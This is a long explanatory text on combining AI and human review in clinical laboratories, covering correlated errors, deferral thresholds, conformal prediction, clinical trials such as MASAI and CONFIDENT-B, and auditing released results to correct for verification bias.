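In practice, human and AI errors can overlap a lot. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists the outcomes of a study in which 21 endoscopists and an AI tool each assessed 504 video clips of bowel lesions. The AI was wrong about 27% of the time and the endoscopists about 23%. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 6.3% of the readings, but both were wrong in 13.0%, a correlation of about 0.36. The endoscopists gave their first answer before they saw the AI's, so the overlap must come from the clips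 or from similarities in how the endoscopists and the AI assessed them.

Staff also find it hard to correct errors they share with the AI, because agreement reassures them. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that when the AI's estimate matched their own, pathology staff became more confident and followed it more closely, even if both were wrong. The paper cites a study by Rosenbacke of physicians who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost no physicians changed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

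In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a limit for the correlation between a person's errors and a model's. Above that limit, no way of combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner. In 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, pairs below the limit gained an average of 4.2%, while those above it gained almost nothing. This supports the general idea that teams gain less when their members' errors overlap.

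Laboratories can't use the formula itself, because it assumes that both partners are about equally accurate and barely better than guessing. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a limit of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. It also leaves out discussion and new information, such as what staff learn from a phone call to the ward.

### Settling disagreements correctly

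When the answers differ, somebody has to decide which one is right, and a pair can lose everything it gained from the second opinion at this point. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 cases if the AI errs on 500 of them and staff on 1,000:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Errors if the pair settles 85% of disagreements correctly |
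|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,400 | 68% | 260 |
| 0.3 | 246 | 1,008 | 75% | 397 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 500 | 500 | 100% | 575 |

At a correlation of 0.3, following the AI in every disagreement would be right 75% of the time and lead to 500 errors. Staff who settle the disagreements must therefore be right in more than 75% of them to improve on the AI alone. If they are right in only half, staff and AI together make 750 errors. In the last row, staff also make every error that the AI makes, so their review can only add errors.

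If the pair is more accurate than either member alone, researchers speak of complementarity. Campagner and colleagues prove when this happens for decisions with two possible answers, on the assumption that the final answer is never changed when the person and the AI agree. Two conditions must then hold:

- When the person overrules the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- When the person gives in to the AI, the AI is right more often than wrong.

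The pair's answer differs from the AI's only when the person overrules it. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains a right answer when the person corrects an AI error and loses one when the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The same reasoning with the roles reversed proves the second condition. A laboratory can check both conditions by recording the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and, once it is known, the correct answer.

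Campagner and colleagues applied the idea to seven clinical studies in which the participants first answered alone and then saw the AI's answer. The pair beat both members in only three. The study of bowel lesions succeeded, and one of knee scans, with 12 radiologists and a simulated AI, did not:

| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Person rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| Person wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
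| Person rightly gave in | 46 | 827 |
| Person wrongly gave in | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy of the person alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of the pair | 77% | 80% |

On the knee scans, the radiologists settled 49% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. The AI had been right in 56% of them, so the radiologists would have done better to follow it every time. The endoscopists settled 69% of their disagreements correctly, up from the 58% in which they had been right at first. They also changed their answer in 418 cases where the AI had agreed with them, so the assumption behind the proof did not fully hold.

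Campagner and colleagues counted 1,339 cases in which participants wrongly overruled the AI and only 169 in which they wrongly gave in, across the four studies where the human-AI pair failed to beat both members. As in Farrell's experiment, participants lost accuracy mostly by rejecting correct answers. These counts suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" the paper warns of, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Participants may have been more stubborn because they had to commit to an answer first, and all four studies used a simulated AI.

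### The average over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of scores, they expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

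The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The pair did better than either alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

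Individual experiments show the same pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying liver cancer (Kiani and colleagues) | 89.8% | 84.2% | 91.4% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases, median score (Sánchez) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Detecting mix-ups (Farrell) | not tested | 92.5% | 81.2% |

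The diagnosis figures come from a trial by Goh and colleagues in which half of the 50 physicians could use GPT-4. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. The trial did not establish why, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

The average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular laboratory, because results varied far more than chance would explain and many experiments used members of the public rather than professionals. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI pair, because whichever of the two scored better alone may have done so partly by luck. In medicine, the choice is often between people with AI and people without it, and for that comparison the average effect was clearly positive.

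Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on 420 papers about generative AI, which includes language models. The pair did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments had not tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that this division of labor was the cause.

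## How should work be divided between AI and staff?

A laboratory can let AI handle some cases alone and give staff the rest, or it can have both assess every case. The first option saves far more work. The second can catch more errors, but only if staff form their own judgment, which depends on what information they see and when.

### Five ways to share the work

Staff have the least work when AI releases the clear cases and holds the rest. They see only the held cases and know that something about each one looked suspicious. They can release the held results that are sound and stop those that are faulty, but nobody sees a faulty result that the AI released. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, staff would review 278, and 20 faulty ones would go out unseen.

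AI can also sort cases by urgency while staff still read all of them. Albert (2025) describes a hospital in Galveston, Texas, where software ranks prostate slides overnight by how likely they are to show cancer. Pathologists open the suspicious slides first so they can order extra stains before a late-morning deadline. One pathologist estimates that this has halved the time she spends sorting cases, though diagnosis takes her as long as before. If the software ranks a cancer too low, a pathologist still reads the slide, though the diagnosis may come later.

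In a third arrangement, a person records a result without seeing the AI's, and the software then raises an alert only if the two results differ. This can catch slips such as an overlooked cell. An error gets through if the person and the AI both make it, or if the person dismisses a correct alert. Staff read every case and reread those where the results differ.

In blind double reading, neither reader sees the other's verdict, and a third person settles disagreements. Breast screening has long used a version of this with two radiologists. In Germany the two read independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, whereas in Britain the second can see the first's opinion. AI can also be added as an extra reader, as in ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.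 Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any examination that the AI scored above a set limit went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had found anything. This catches cancers that both radiologists missed, provided the people at the meeting take the AI's score seriously.

Finally, staff can see the AI's result from the start. They work faster because they can go straight to the spots it marks, and they can correct any AI error they notice. But this arrangement exposes them most to automation bias, and the laboratory has no record of what they would have decided alone.

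A rough calculation shows how much the arrangements could differ. Suppose that staff reading on their own find 70 of the 100 faulty results and wrongly hold 1% of the sound ones, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Suppose also that they decide correctly 90% of the time when they examine a flagged or disputed result, but that if they see the AI's verdict from the start, they find only 40% of the faulty results it did not flag.

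| Arrangement | Readings by staff | Faulty results released | Sound results withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI releases clear cases | 278 | 28 | 20 |
| AI sorts by urgency | 10,000 | 30 | 99 |
| Person first, AI checks | 10,220 | 8 | 119 |
| Both blind, third person settles | 10,331 | 10 | 31 |
| AI's verdict shown from the start | 10,000 | 20 | 117 |

On these assumptions, letting the AI release clear cases is about as safe as having staff read everything, and it requires only 3% as many readings. Having staff read first and the AI check would stop about 20 more faulty results a day, but would require roughly 500 extra readings for each one. Blind reading lets through slightly more faulty results than having the AI check staff readings, but it withholds far fewer sound ones because a third person reviews any result that only staff or only the AI would hold. Both of these two-reader arrangements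 lose part of their advantage if staff and AI tend to make the same errors.

### When should the AI refer a case?

Deferral means that the AI hands over a case on which it is likely to be wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong, but also on how good the reviewer is and what a review costs. Let p be the AI's chance of error on the case, h the reviewer's chance of error, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. The laboratory should refer the case if

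p × C > c + h × C.

The AI should refer a case to staff when the expected cost of accepting its answer exceeds the expected cost of a review. Suppose an error costs 1,000, a reviewer's time costs 5 and the reviewer errs on 2% of cases. The expected cost of a review is then 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25, so the AI should refer every case on which its chance of error exceeds 2.5%. At a 1% chance of error, accepting the answer has an expected cost of 10, so a review would add 15. At 6%, accepting the answer has an expected cost of 60, so a review would save 35.

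Dividing both sides by C gives p > h + c/C. Even if reviews were free, the laboratory should not refer a case on which the reviewer is more likely to err than the AI. Reviewers tend to do worse on the difficult cases the AI refers than on average ones. If they err on 10% of the referred cases, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 10.5%. A laboratory that measures its staff's error rate on ordinary cases will therefore refer too many cases.

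The rule works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated. For example, the AI should be wrong on about 3% of the cases to which it assigns an error probability of 3%. If it assigns 1% to a group of cases but is wrong on 4% of them, the laboratory would accept these answers at an expected cost of 40 each, although a review would cost only 25. This can happen even when the AUC is good, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every probability were divided by four.

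Neural networks tend to be overconfident. To correct this, a laboratory can compare a network's probabilities with the outcomes in a separate set of cases and fit a curve that adjusts the probabilities to match. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) did this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* for a network that recognizes skin cancer. On 50 test images, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 11 to 6 percentage points. Fifty images are too few to set an error threshold of 2.5%. Even in 1,000 cases with that error rate, chance could produce anywhere from 15 to 35 errors.

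### Learning from past cases when to defer

The deferral rule depends on the reviewer's error rate for each kind of case, which software can estimate from past decisions. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the diagnostic model and the referral rule together. One version of their method estimates the probable diagnosis for each case, the answer a person would probably give, and how that answer would change the diagnosis. If the expected benefit of asking the person outweighs the effort, the software refers the case. During training, errors on cases that the software would refer anyway are given little weight, so training focuses on the cases the model has to decide itself.

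One test used 127 slides of lymph nodes that pathologists had read under time pressure. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that contained 10% of the slides. A model trained in the usual way was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors on it. But the jointly trained model made more errors than the other model on slides that the pathologists read almost perfectly.

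The group contained only about 13 slides, so the improvement amounts to roughly four. The combined penalty for errors and questions fell by only 2% overall. Simpler models, which could not learn everything and had to specialize, gained up to 20%. But a specialized model relies on staff for the cases it has neglected, so it could do worse than an ordinary model if the experienced staff leave or the laboratory has to run it without review.

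Most laboratories can't retrain a commercial product anyway. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and needs only its confidence score. The final version of the study appeared in 2023. CoDoC works as follows:

1. The developers collect past cases for which they know the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and the confirmed diagnosis.
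2. For each score, the software estimates how often clinicians are right about diseased patients and about healthy ones. Few cases have exactly the same score, so it smooths the estimates across neighboring scores.
3. It then calculates the advantage of asking a clinician at each score. If the AI says "cancer", asking changes the verdict only when the clinician says "no cancer". This is a gain if the patient is healthy and a loss if she is not. The developers choose how heavily a missed cancer counts compared with a false alarm.
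4. For a new case, the clinician decides if the advantage is positive at that score. Otherwise the AI's verdict stands.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. The usual double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. In one setting, with CoDoC deferring some cases to double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. These figures imply about a fifth fewer false alarms (a quarter, according to the abstract).

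CoDoC helped less with chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It improved the specificity of three of five commercial AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but the two best systems, which were much more accurate than the radiologists, gained nothing. As a check, the investigators used the correct answers to set the deferral rule, and there was still almost no gain. A laboratory could run the same check on its own past cases before paying for reviewers. If even the best possible rule shows no gain, referring cases by confidence score will not improve accuracy.

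These results come from simulations with stored readings. In practice, a reader who receives only referred cases would see more disease and more difficult images, and might read them differently. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, calls the medical setting hypothetical. A later system for grading liver scarring on CT scans builds on the same idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the number of scans a radiologist had to assess by 73.7 to 92.0%. Deferral is worthwhile when the model and the reader have different strengths, and here the radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis and the model at recognizing early scarring.

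### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to choose which cases to refer. The AI gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and the laboratory decides in advance how often the set may fail to include the right one. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the method to prostate biopsies. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

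1. The laboratory sets aside cases with known diagnoses that the model has not seen in training, for example 999 biopsies.
2. For each biopsy, the software calculates how badly the model did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave cancer a probability of 0.9 and the biopsy did contain cancer, the score is 0.1.
3. The software ranks the scores from low to high. If the laboratory accepts a failure rate of 5%, the 950th score becomes the limit.
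4. For a new biopsy, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be within the limit. If it contains exactly one diagnosis, the AI reports it. If it contains several or none, the case goes to a pathologist.

Suppose the limit is 0.7. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. A biopsy with probabilities of 0.97 for cancer and 0.03 for benign tissue gets a single diagnosis, cancer. A biopsy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both diagnoses, so a pathologist reads it.

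The method works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. If the new biopsy comes from the same mix of cases as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis.

The error rate among the cases that the AI reports alone can be higher than 5%. If 1,000 biopsies produce 50 sets without the right diagnosis and 200 sets with both diagnoses, all 50 failures are among the 800 cases that the AI reports alone, an error rate of 6.25%. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If only 1% of biopsies contained cancer, the sets could omit cancer every time it was present and still include the right diagnosis 99% of the time. A laboratory can prevent this by calculating a separate limit for each diagnosis.

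A new scanner or a different group of patients can invalidate conformal prediction's guarantee, because new cases then no longer resemble the old ones. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, note that uncertainty estimates can identify cases for closer review, but only if the laboratory validates those estimates. Conformal prediction also doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy, so it may refer a case on which the pathologist is even less reliable than the AI.

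### Trials in routine work

The CONFIDENT-B trial in Utrecht tested the fifth arrangement, in which pathologists see the AI's marks from the start. Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*. Pathologists examined specimens of the lymph nodes to which breast cancer usually spreads first, reading 100 with AI and 90 without. The hospital alternated between the two methods instead of assigning specimens at random. In both groups, if a pathologist saw no tumor on the ordinary slides, the laboratory used special stains, which cost about €25 each and make tumor cells easier to see, to check for missed tumor cells.

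| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metastases seen on the ordinary slides | 15 of 25 | 19 of 34 |
| Small metastases (under 2 mm) seen | 8 of 10 | 7 of 14 |
| Isolated tumor cells seen | 3 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Time per specimen for the ordinary slides | 3 min 41 s | 6 min 4 s |

In the trial's main result, pathologists with AI were 32% less likely to need the special stains to find a metastasis. This figure depends on an adjustment for the size of the metastases. Before the adjustment, pathologists needed the stains for 40% of metastases with AI and 44% without AI, which is practically the same. The adjustment is reasonable because the AI group had, by chance, more isolated tumor cells, which are hard to see. But the whole trial had only 59 metastases, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The time saving is large, but it comes from only 27 timed readings.

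The trial also shows how errors can go unnoticed even when a person sees the AI's output. In the AI group, the software outlined 18 of the 25 metastases, but the pathologists reported only 15. The ones they missed included a small metastasis, the kind that can change treatment. The software made about ten marks per slide, or nearly 100 per specimen, and most of them pointed to harmless structures such as blood vessels. A pathologist who dismisses that many marks can easily dismiss a correct one. The special stains caught the missed metastases, so this arrangement was safe partly because a separate test followed the pathologists' review.

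Yousef and colleagues describe a controlled study by Retamero and colleagues, in which three pathologists read 167 slides for a similar task. AI raised their average sensitivity from 81.2% to 93.2%, though this difference could be due to chance. It also cut the time per slide from 129 to 58 seconds, a saving of 55%, compared with 39% per specimen in Utrecht. Savings may well be smaller in daily work than in experiments, although the two studies used different software and measured time differently.

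The largest randomized comparison, the Swedish mammography trial MASAI mentioned earlier, comes from outside the laboratory. Its workflow combined several of the arrangements. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The staff saved work mainly by reading most examinations once instead of twice. If nine examinations in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, ten examinations take 11 readings instead of 20, a reduction of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the actual reduction as 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.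 The radiologists therefore found more cancers with less work and no more false alarms.

The figures imply that radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (82 instead of 93). Many of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, calls finding them a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women would have become ill without treatment.

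MASAI is good evidence for using an AI score to decide how to divide human attention. It does not show which part of the workflow helped, because the trial introduced the sorting and the marks together. It also did not test releasing results that nobody has read, which is what a clinical chemistry laboratory would most like to do.

### Do explanations or confidence scores help reviewers?

Showing reviewers the AI's verdict would do less harm if they could tell when it is wrong. Developers often try to help them by adding explanations, such as a heat map of the regions that influenced the verdict. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021) tested this idea with 1,626 people, who judged book and beer reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people were, so each had a chance to correct the other.

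People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. But adding explanations didn't improve people's results compared with showing them only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. In a pilot study, people were less inclined to accept wrong advice when the software highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer as well as those that supported its own.

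These were members of the public judging everyday texts, and a specialist may get more out of an explanation. For example, a pathologist can check whether a highlighted spot contains tumor cells. But the overlooked metastasis in Utrecht shows that even a correct mark may not be enough. Yousef and colleagues accept heat maps as an aid in reviewing errors but warn against treating them as faithful explanations or as proof that a model is valid.

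Confidence scores have mixed results too. Cao and colleagues had laypeople assess photographs of moles with the help of an AI that was right on 12 of 15. Calibrated percentages were no better than uncalibrated ones at helping people decide when to rely on the AI. Presenting the same information as a frequency, such as the number of similar cases out of 100 in which the AI is right, seemed to help. An earlier experiment they cite found that frequencies improved people's trust in the AI but not the accuracy of their decisions. In another experiment they cite, people relied more on an AI when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which is no better than guessing.

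The timing of the advice may matter more than its format. Cao and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had to wait for it or were otherwise slowed down. A laboratory can get a similar effect by asking for the reviewer's own verdict before showing the AI's advice. It can also use the confidence score to decide which cases to refer, so reviewers do not have to interpret the number.

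### Designing a system that releases results

Suppose the laboratory with 10,000 results a day wants its AI to release clear results and hold the rest. It should first list what could go wrong, how much harm each failure would do and how likely someone is to notice it in time.

| Failure | Harm | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| Burst red cells raise the potassium | Possible wrong treatment | High, because the analyzer can measure hemolysis |
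| Tube contains another patient's blood | Possible wrong treatment of two patients | Low if the two patients have similar results |
| Analyzer reads slightly too high | Small for each patient, but many patients | Low at first |
| AI receives results in the wrong unit | Many wrong decisions | High if the number of held results jumps |
| AI stops working | Delays for everyone | Very high |

Engineers often rank failures by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and detectability. This can hide the worst ones, because a rare but fatal mix-up may get the same score as a frequent nuisance. It is safer to look first at failures that are both severe and hard to notice. More review of the same numbers will not solve such failures. Before a transfusion, for example, checking the blood group on a second, separately taken sample gives much better protection.

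The laboratory should then run the system silently on live samples, without showing staff its output. According to Yousef and colleagues, this can reveal how well a system performs on incoming cases, how fast and reliable it is, and whether it can read the laboratory's data. It cannot show how staff will react to the output, so the laboratory needs a second, limited trial in which staff work with the system. The laboratory should decide beforehand which results would make it stop the trial.

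Thresholds should depend on the test. For a system that releases results, the simple deferral rule needs a small change, because missing a faulty result and withholding a sound one have different costs. Let s be the probability that a result is faulty, m the share of faulty results that reviewers miss, and f the share of sound results that they wrongly withhold. If a false release costs R, a wrongly withheld result costs H and a review costs c, the system should hold a result when

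s × (1 − m) × R > c + (1 − s) × f × H.

The left side is the harm a review is expected to prevent. Suppose that reviewers miss 20% of faulty results and wrongly withhold 1% of sound ones, that a review costs 5, and that a wrongly withheld result costs 10. For a potassium result, where a false release might cost 1,000, the system should hold every result with a suspicion above 0.64%. For a vitamin D result, where a false release might cost 50, the threshold is 12.7%. The laboratory must recheck these thresholds after every software update, because an update can change what a given score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version of a mammography system gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%.

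A low threshold may fill the queue faster than staff can clear it. If each of the 278 held results takes three minutes, reviewing them takes 14 hours a day. Adding staff is often difficult. Giesriegl, Mrazek and Cadamuro note in *How laboratory medicine will change in the near future* that the number of laboratory specialists has not kept pace with the growth in testing. If staff cannot keep up, it is better to raise the thresholds for the least harmful errors than to have staff skim everything. Albert reports that physicians at Emory University largely ignored an AI alert for bleeding in the brain because it went off too often for patients already in the hospital, many of whom had just had surgery and were expected to have some blood there.

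Reviewers should see the facts behind a hold, such as hemolysis that the analyzer has measured. But if a model flags a possible mix-up, or proposes a cell type or a tumor grade, reviewers should record their own answer before they see the model's. The laboratory also needs a written rule for disagreements, such as asking a second person or requesting a new sample. Otherwise the reviewer will simply choose between the two answers. The laboratory can also add some ordinary results to the review queue so that reviewers don't assume every result there has a fault.

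Staff also need regular practice without AI. The hospital in Galveston doesn't give residents their own access to the prostate software, and fellows get access only after six months, because their teachers first want to see what they can do alone. For experienced technologists, the laboratory could hold some sessions each month where they verify results by hand, including a few faulty ones with known answers. Giesriegl and colleagues warn that relying on AI may give people fewer chances to learn from errors, so the laboratory should also tell reviewers which errors they missed.

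Finally, the laboratory needs a plan for days when the AI is unavailable or staff no longer trust its output. Staff could not review all 10,000 results, so the plan should specify which results they will verify by hand, such as urgent potassium results, which the older written rules can release, and which can wait. It should also name the person who may switch the AI off, and staff should rehearse the procedure while the AI is still working.

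## How can a laboratory estimate the errors that nobody noticed?

A laboratory that checks only the results its AI flags will not find the faulty results that the AI released. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, the AI flags 80 faulty results and releases another 20, so its sensitivity is 80%. Staff who check only the 278 flagged results find the 80 faulty ones but not the other 20, so they calculate a sensitivity of 100%. They also greatly underestimate the AI's specificity, at 0%, because the only sound results they check are false holds.

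Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects which cases people check against the reference standard. Even planned studies often have it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies in major medical journals.

### What complaints and incident reports miss

Clinicians catch some of the errors that the AI releases. A doctor may phone the laboratory about a potassium value that does not fit the patient. But the doctor has to notice the discrepancy, suspect the laboratory and take the time to report it, so many errors go unreported.

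The gap between the errors that occur and those that staff report is best known from intensive care. *Beyond Human Error* cites a systematic review in which observers watching staff counted 0.95 medication errors per patient per day. Voluntary reports captured as few as 0.02, nearly 50 times fewer.

Laboratory reporting systems also record few errors. *Analysis and actions after laboratory errors in a Chinese university hospital* covers a laboratory that serves 31 clinical departments. It documented 83 errors between March 2016 and April 2023, about one a month, although staff had to report any incident that significantly affected a patient. At the St. Louis error rate, a laboratory with 10,000 results a day would reach 83 errors in less than four days, or 12 days excluding hemolyzed samples. The Chinese laboratory may be smaller, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

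Errors made by software are even harder to report, because a clinician who receives a wrong result usually cannot tell that software released it. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an Australian interview study, a member of a hospital's informatics team said of errors caused by computer systems that "you don't have anything that can alert you". The team depended on clinicians to report them. Even when an error is reported, its cause may remain unknown. It was undetermined in 14.4% of cases in the voluntary reports on laboratory testing that *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors* analyzes.

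National databases have similar gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that US rules require manufacturers to report adverse events but make reporting optional for health professionals, and that the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well the US database captures the problems of AI devices. A laboratory should investigate every complaint, but a low number of complaints is not evidence of a low error rate.

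### Auditing released results at random

The most direct way to estimate missed errors is to check a random sample of the results the AI released. A computer should draw the sample, because staff would tend to pick results that look odd or are easy to check.

The check must also use more information than the AI had. For a potassium result, staff could look at the tube, repeat the measurement on another analyzer and ask the ward whether the value fits the patient. The check has to happen soon after the result is released, before the sample deteriorates or the laboratory throws it away.

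A small audit reveals little when errors are rare. In the example, the AI releases 9,722 results a day, of which 20, or 0.21%, are faulty. An audit of 300 of these results has about a 54% chance (0.99794^300) of finding no faulty ones.

By the rule of three, a laboratory that audits about 600 results and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of its releases are faulty. But if the true rate is 0.21%, an audit of that size has only a 29% chance of finding no errors. A larger audit that allows a few errors is more likely to succeed. The laboratory can draw the same conclusion if it audits 2,600 results and finds no more than seven faulty ones, and its chance of passing rises to about 82%. Over a month, that means checking about 90 results a day.

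An audit can also provide an estimate of the AI's sensitivity. Suppose staff audit 600 of the 9,722 released results and find one faulty. Each audited result stands for 9,722 / 600 = 16.2 released ones, so the AI probably missed about 16 faults. If staff recognized all 80 faulty results among the flagged ones, the estimated sensitivity is

80 / (80 + 16) = 83%.

This estimate is close to the true 80%, but partly by luck. The audit found only one fault in 600 results, so the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed faults runs from 1 to about 90, and the sensitivity could be from 47% to 99%. The estimate would have been 100% if the audit had included no faulty results, and 71% if it had included two.

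The width of this interval depends almost entirely on how many results staff audit, not on how many the laboratory releases. Large and small laboratories therefore need to audit about the same number of results.

### Correcting for cases that nobody checked

Often a laboratory has checked only some of the flagged results as well. Begg and Greenes developed a correction for this situation. It takes the share of faulty cases among those checked and applies it to all cases with the same verdict:

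- F = all flagged cases × the share of checked flagged cases that are faulty
- U = all unflagged cases × the share of checked unflagged cases that are faulty
- corrected sensitivity = F / (F + U)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some of them then have a biopsy:

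| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all | 67 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. After the correction, it detected an estimated 67 of 117, or 57%. The correction also raised its specificity from 58% to 91%. The scan was therefore poor at finding cancer and good at ruling it out, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

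The correction assumes that, among cases with the same verdict, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether the case is faulty. Complaints violate this assumption because clinicians are more likely to query faulty results. Suppose they query 40 of the 9,722 released results and 10 prove to be faulty. Applying this 25% to all released results would give an estimate of 2,430 missed faults and a sensitivity of 3% for the AI. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend checking a random sample of the cases that test negative.

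In a prostate cancer study, 403 men had three screening tests each, and 221 tested negative on all three. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, because a computer program had marked a suspicious spot on his scan. The Begg and Greenes correction would assign his result to the other 220. Day and colleagues prefer multiple imputation when there are several tests. This method repeatedly fills in the missing diagnoses with plausible values, based on what is known about each man, and combines the results. It can use more information than the Begg and Greenes correction, but it also relies on the assumption that men without a biopsy resemble otherwise similar men who had one.

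Even if the assumption holds, the correction is unreliable when the audit finds few missed cases. In the scan example, the corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find cancer, and 87% if only one does. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. The correction was much more stable in a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases, where finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the corrected sensitivity by only about three percentage points.

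Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants, 10% of whom, mostly people with high test scores, had a definitive diagnosis. The AUC estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had a definitive diagnosis. Checking more people did not necessarily help. The estimates varied more when 60% had a definitive diagnosis but hardly anyone with a low score did than when 10% had one but the checks were spread more evenly. A laboratory that thoroughly checks the AI's flags but rarely its releases will have the same problem.

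### Checking risky results more often

In a random audit, staff spend most of their time checking results that are almost certainly sound. A laboratory can find more errors by auditing a larger share of the risky results, such as those just below the AI's threshold for flagging.

Suppose 722 of the 9,722 released results scored just below the threshold, and these include 14 of the 20 faulty ones. The other 9,000 include 6. On average, an audit of 600 results chosen at random from the whole set would find 1.2 faulty ones, whereas an audit of 300 chosen at random from each group would find about 6.

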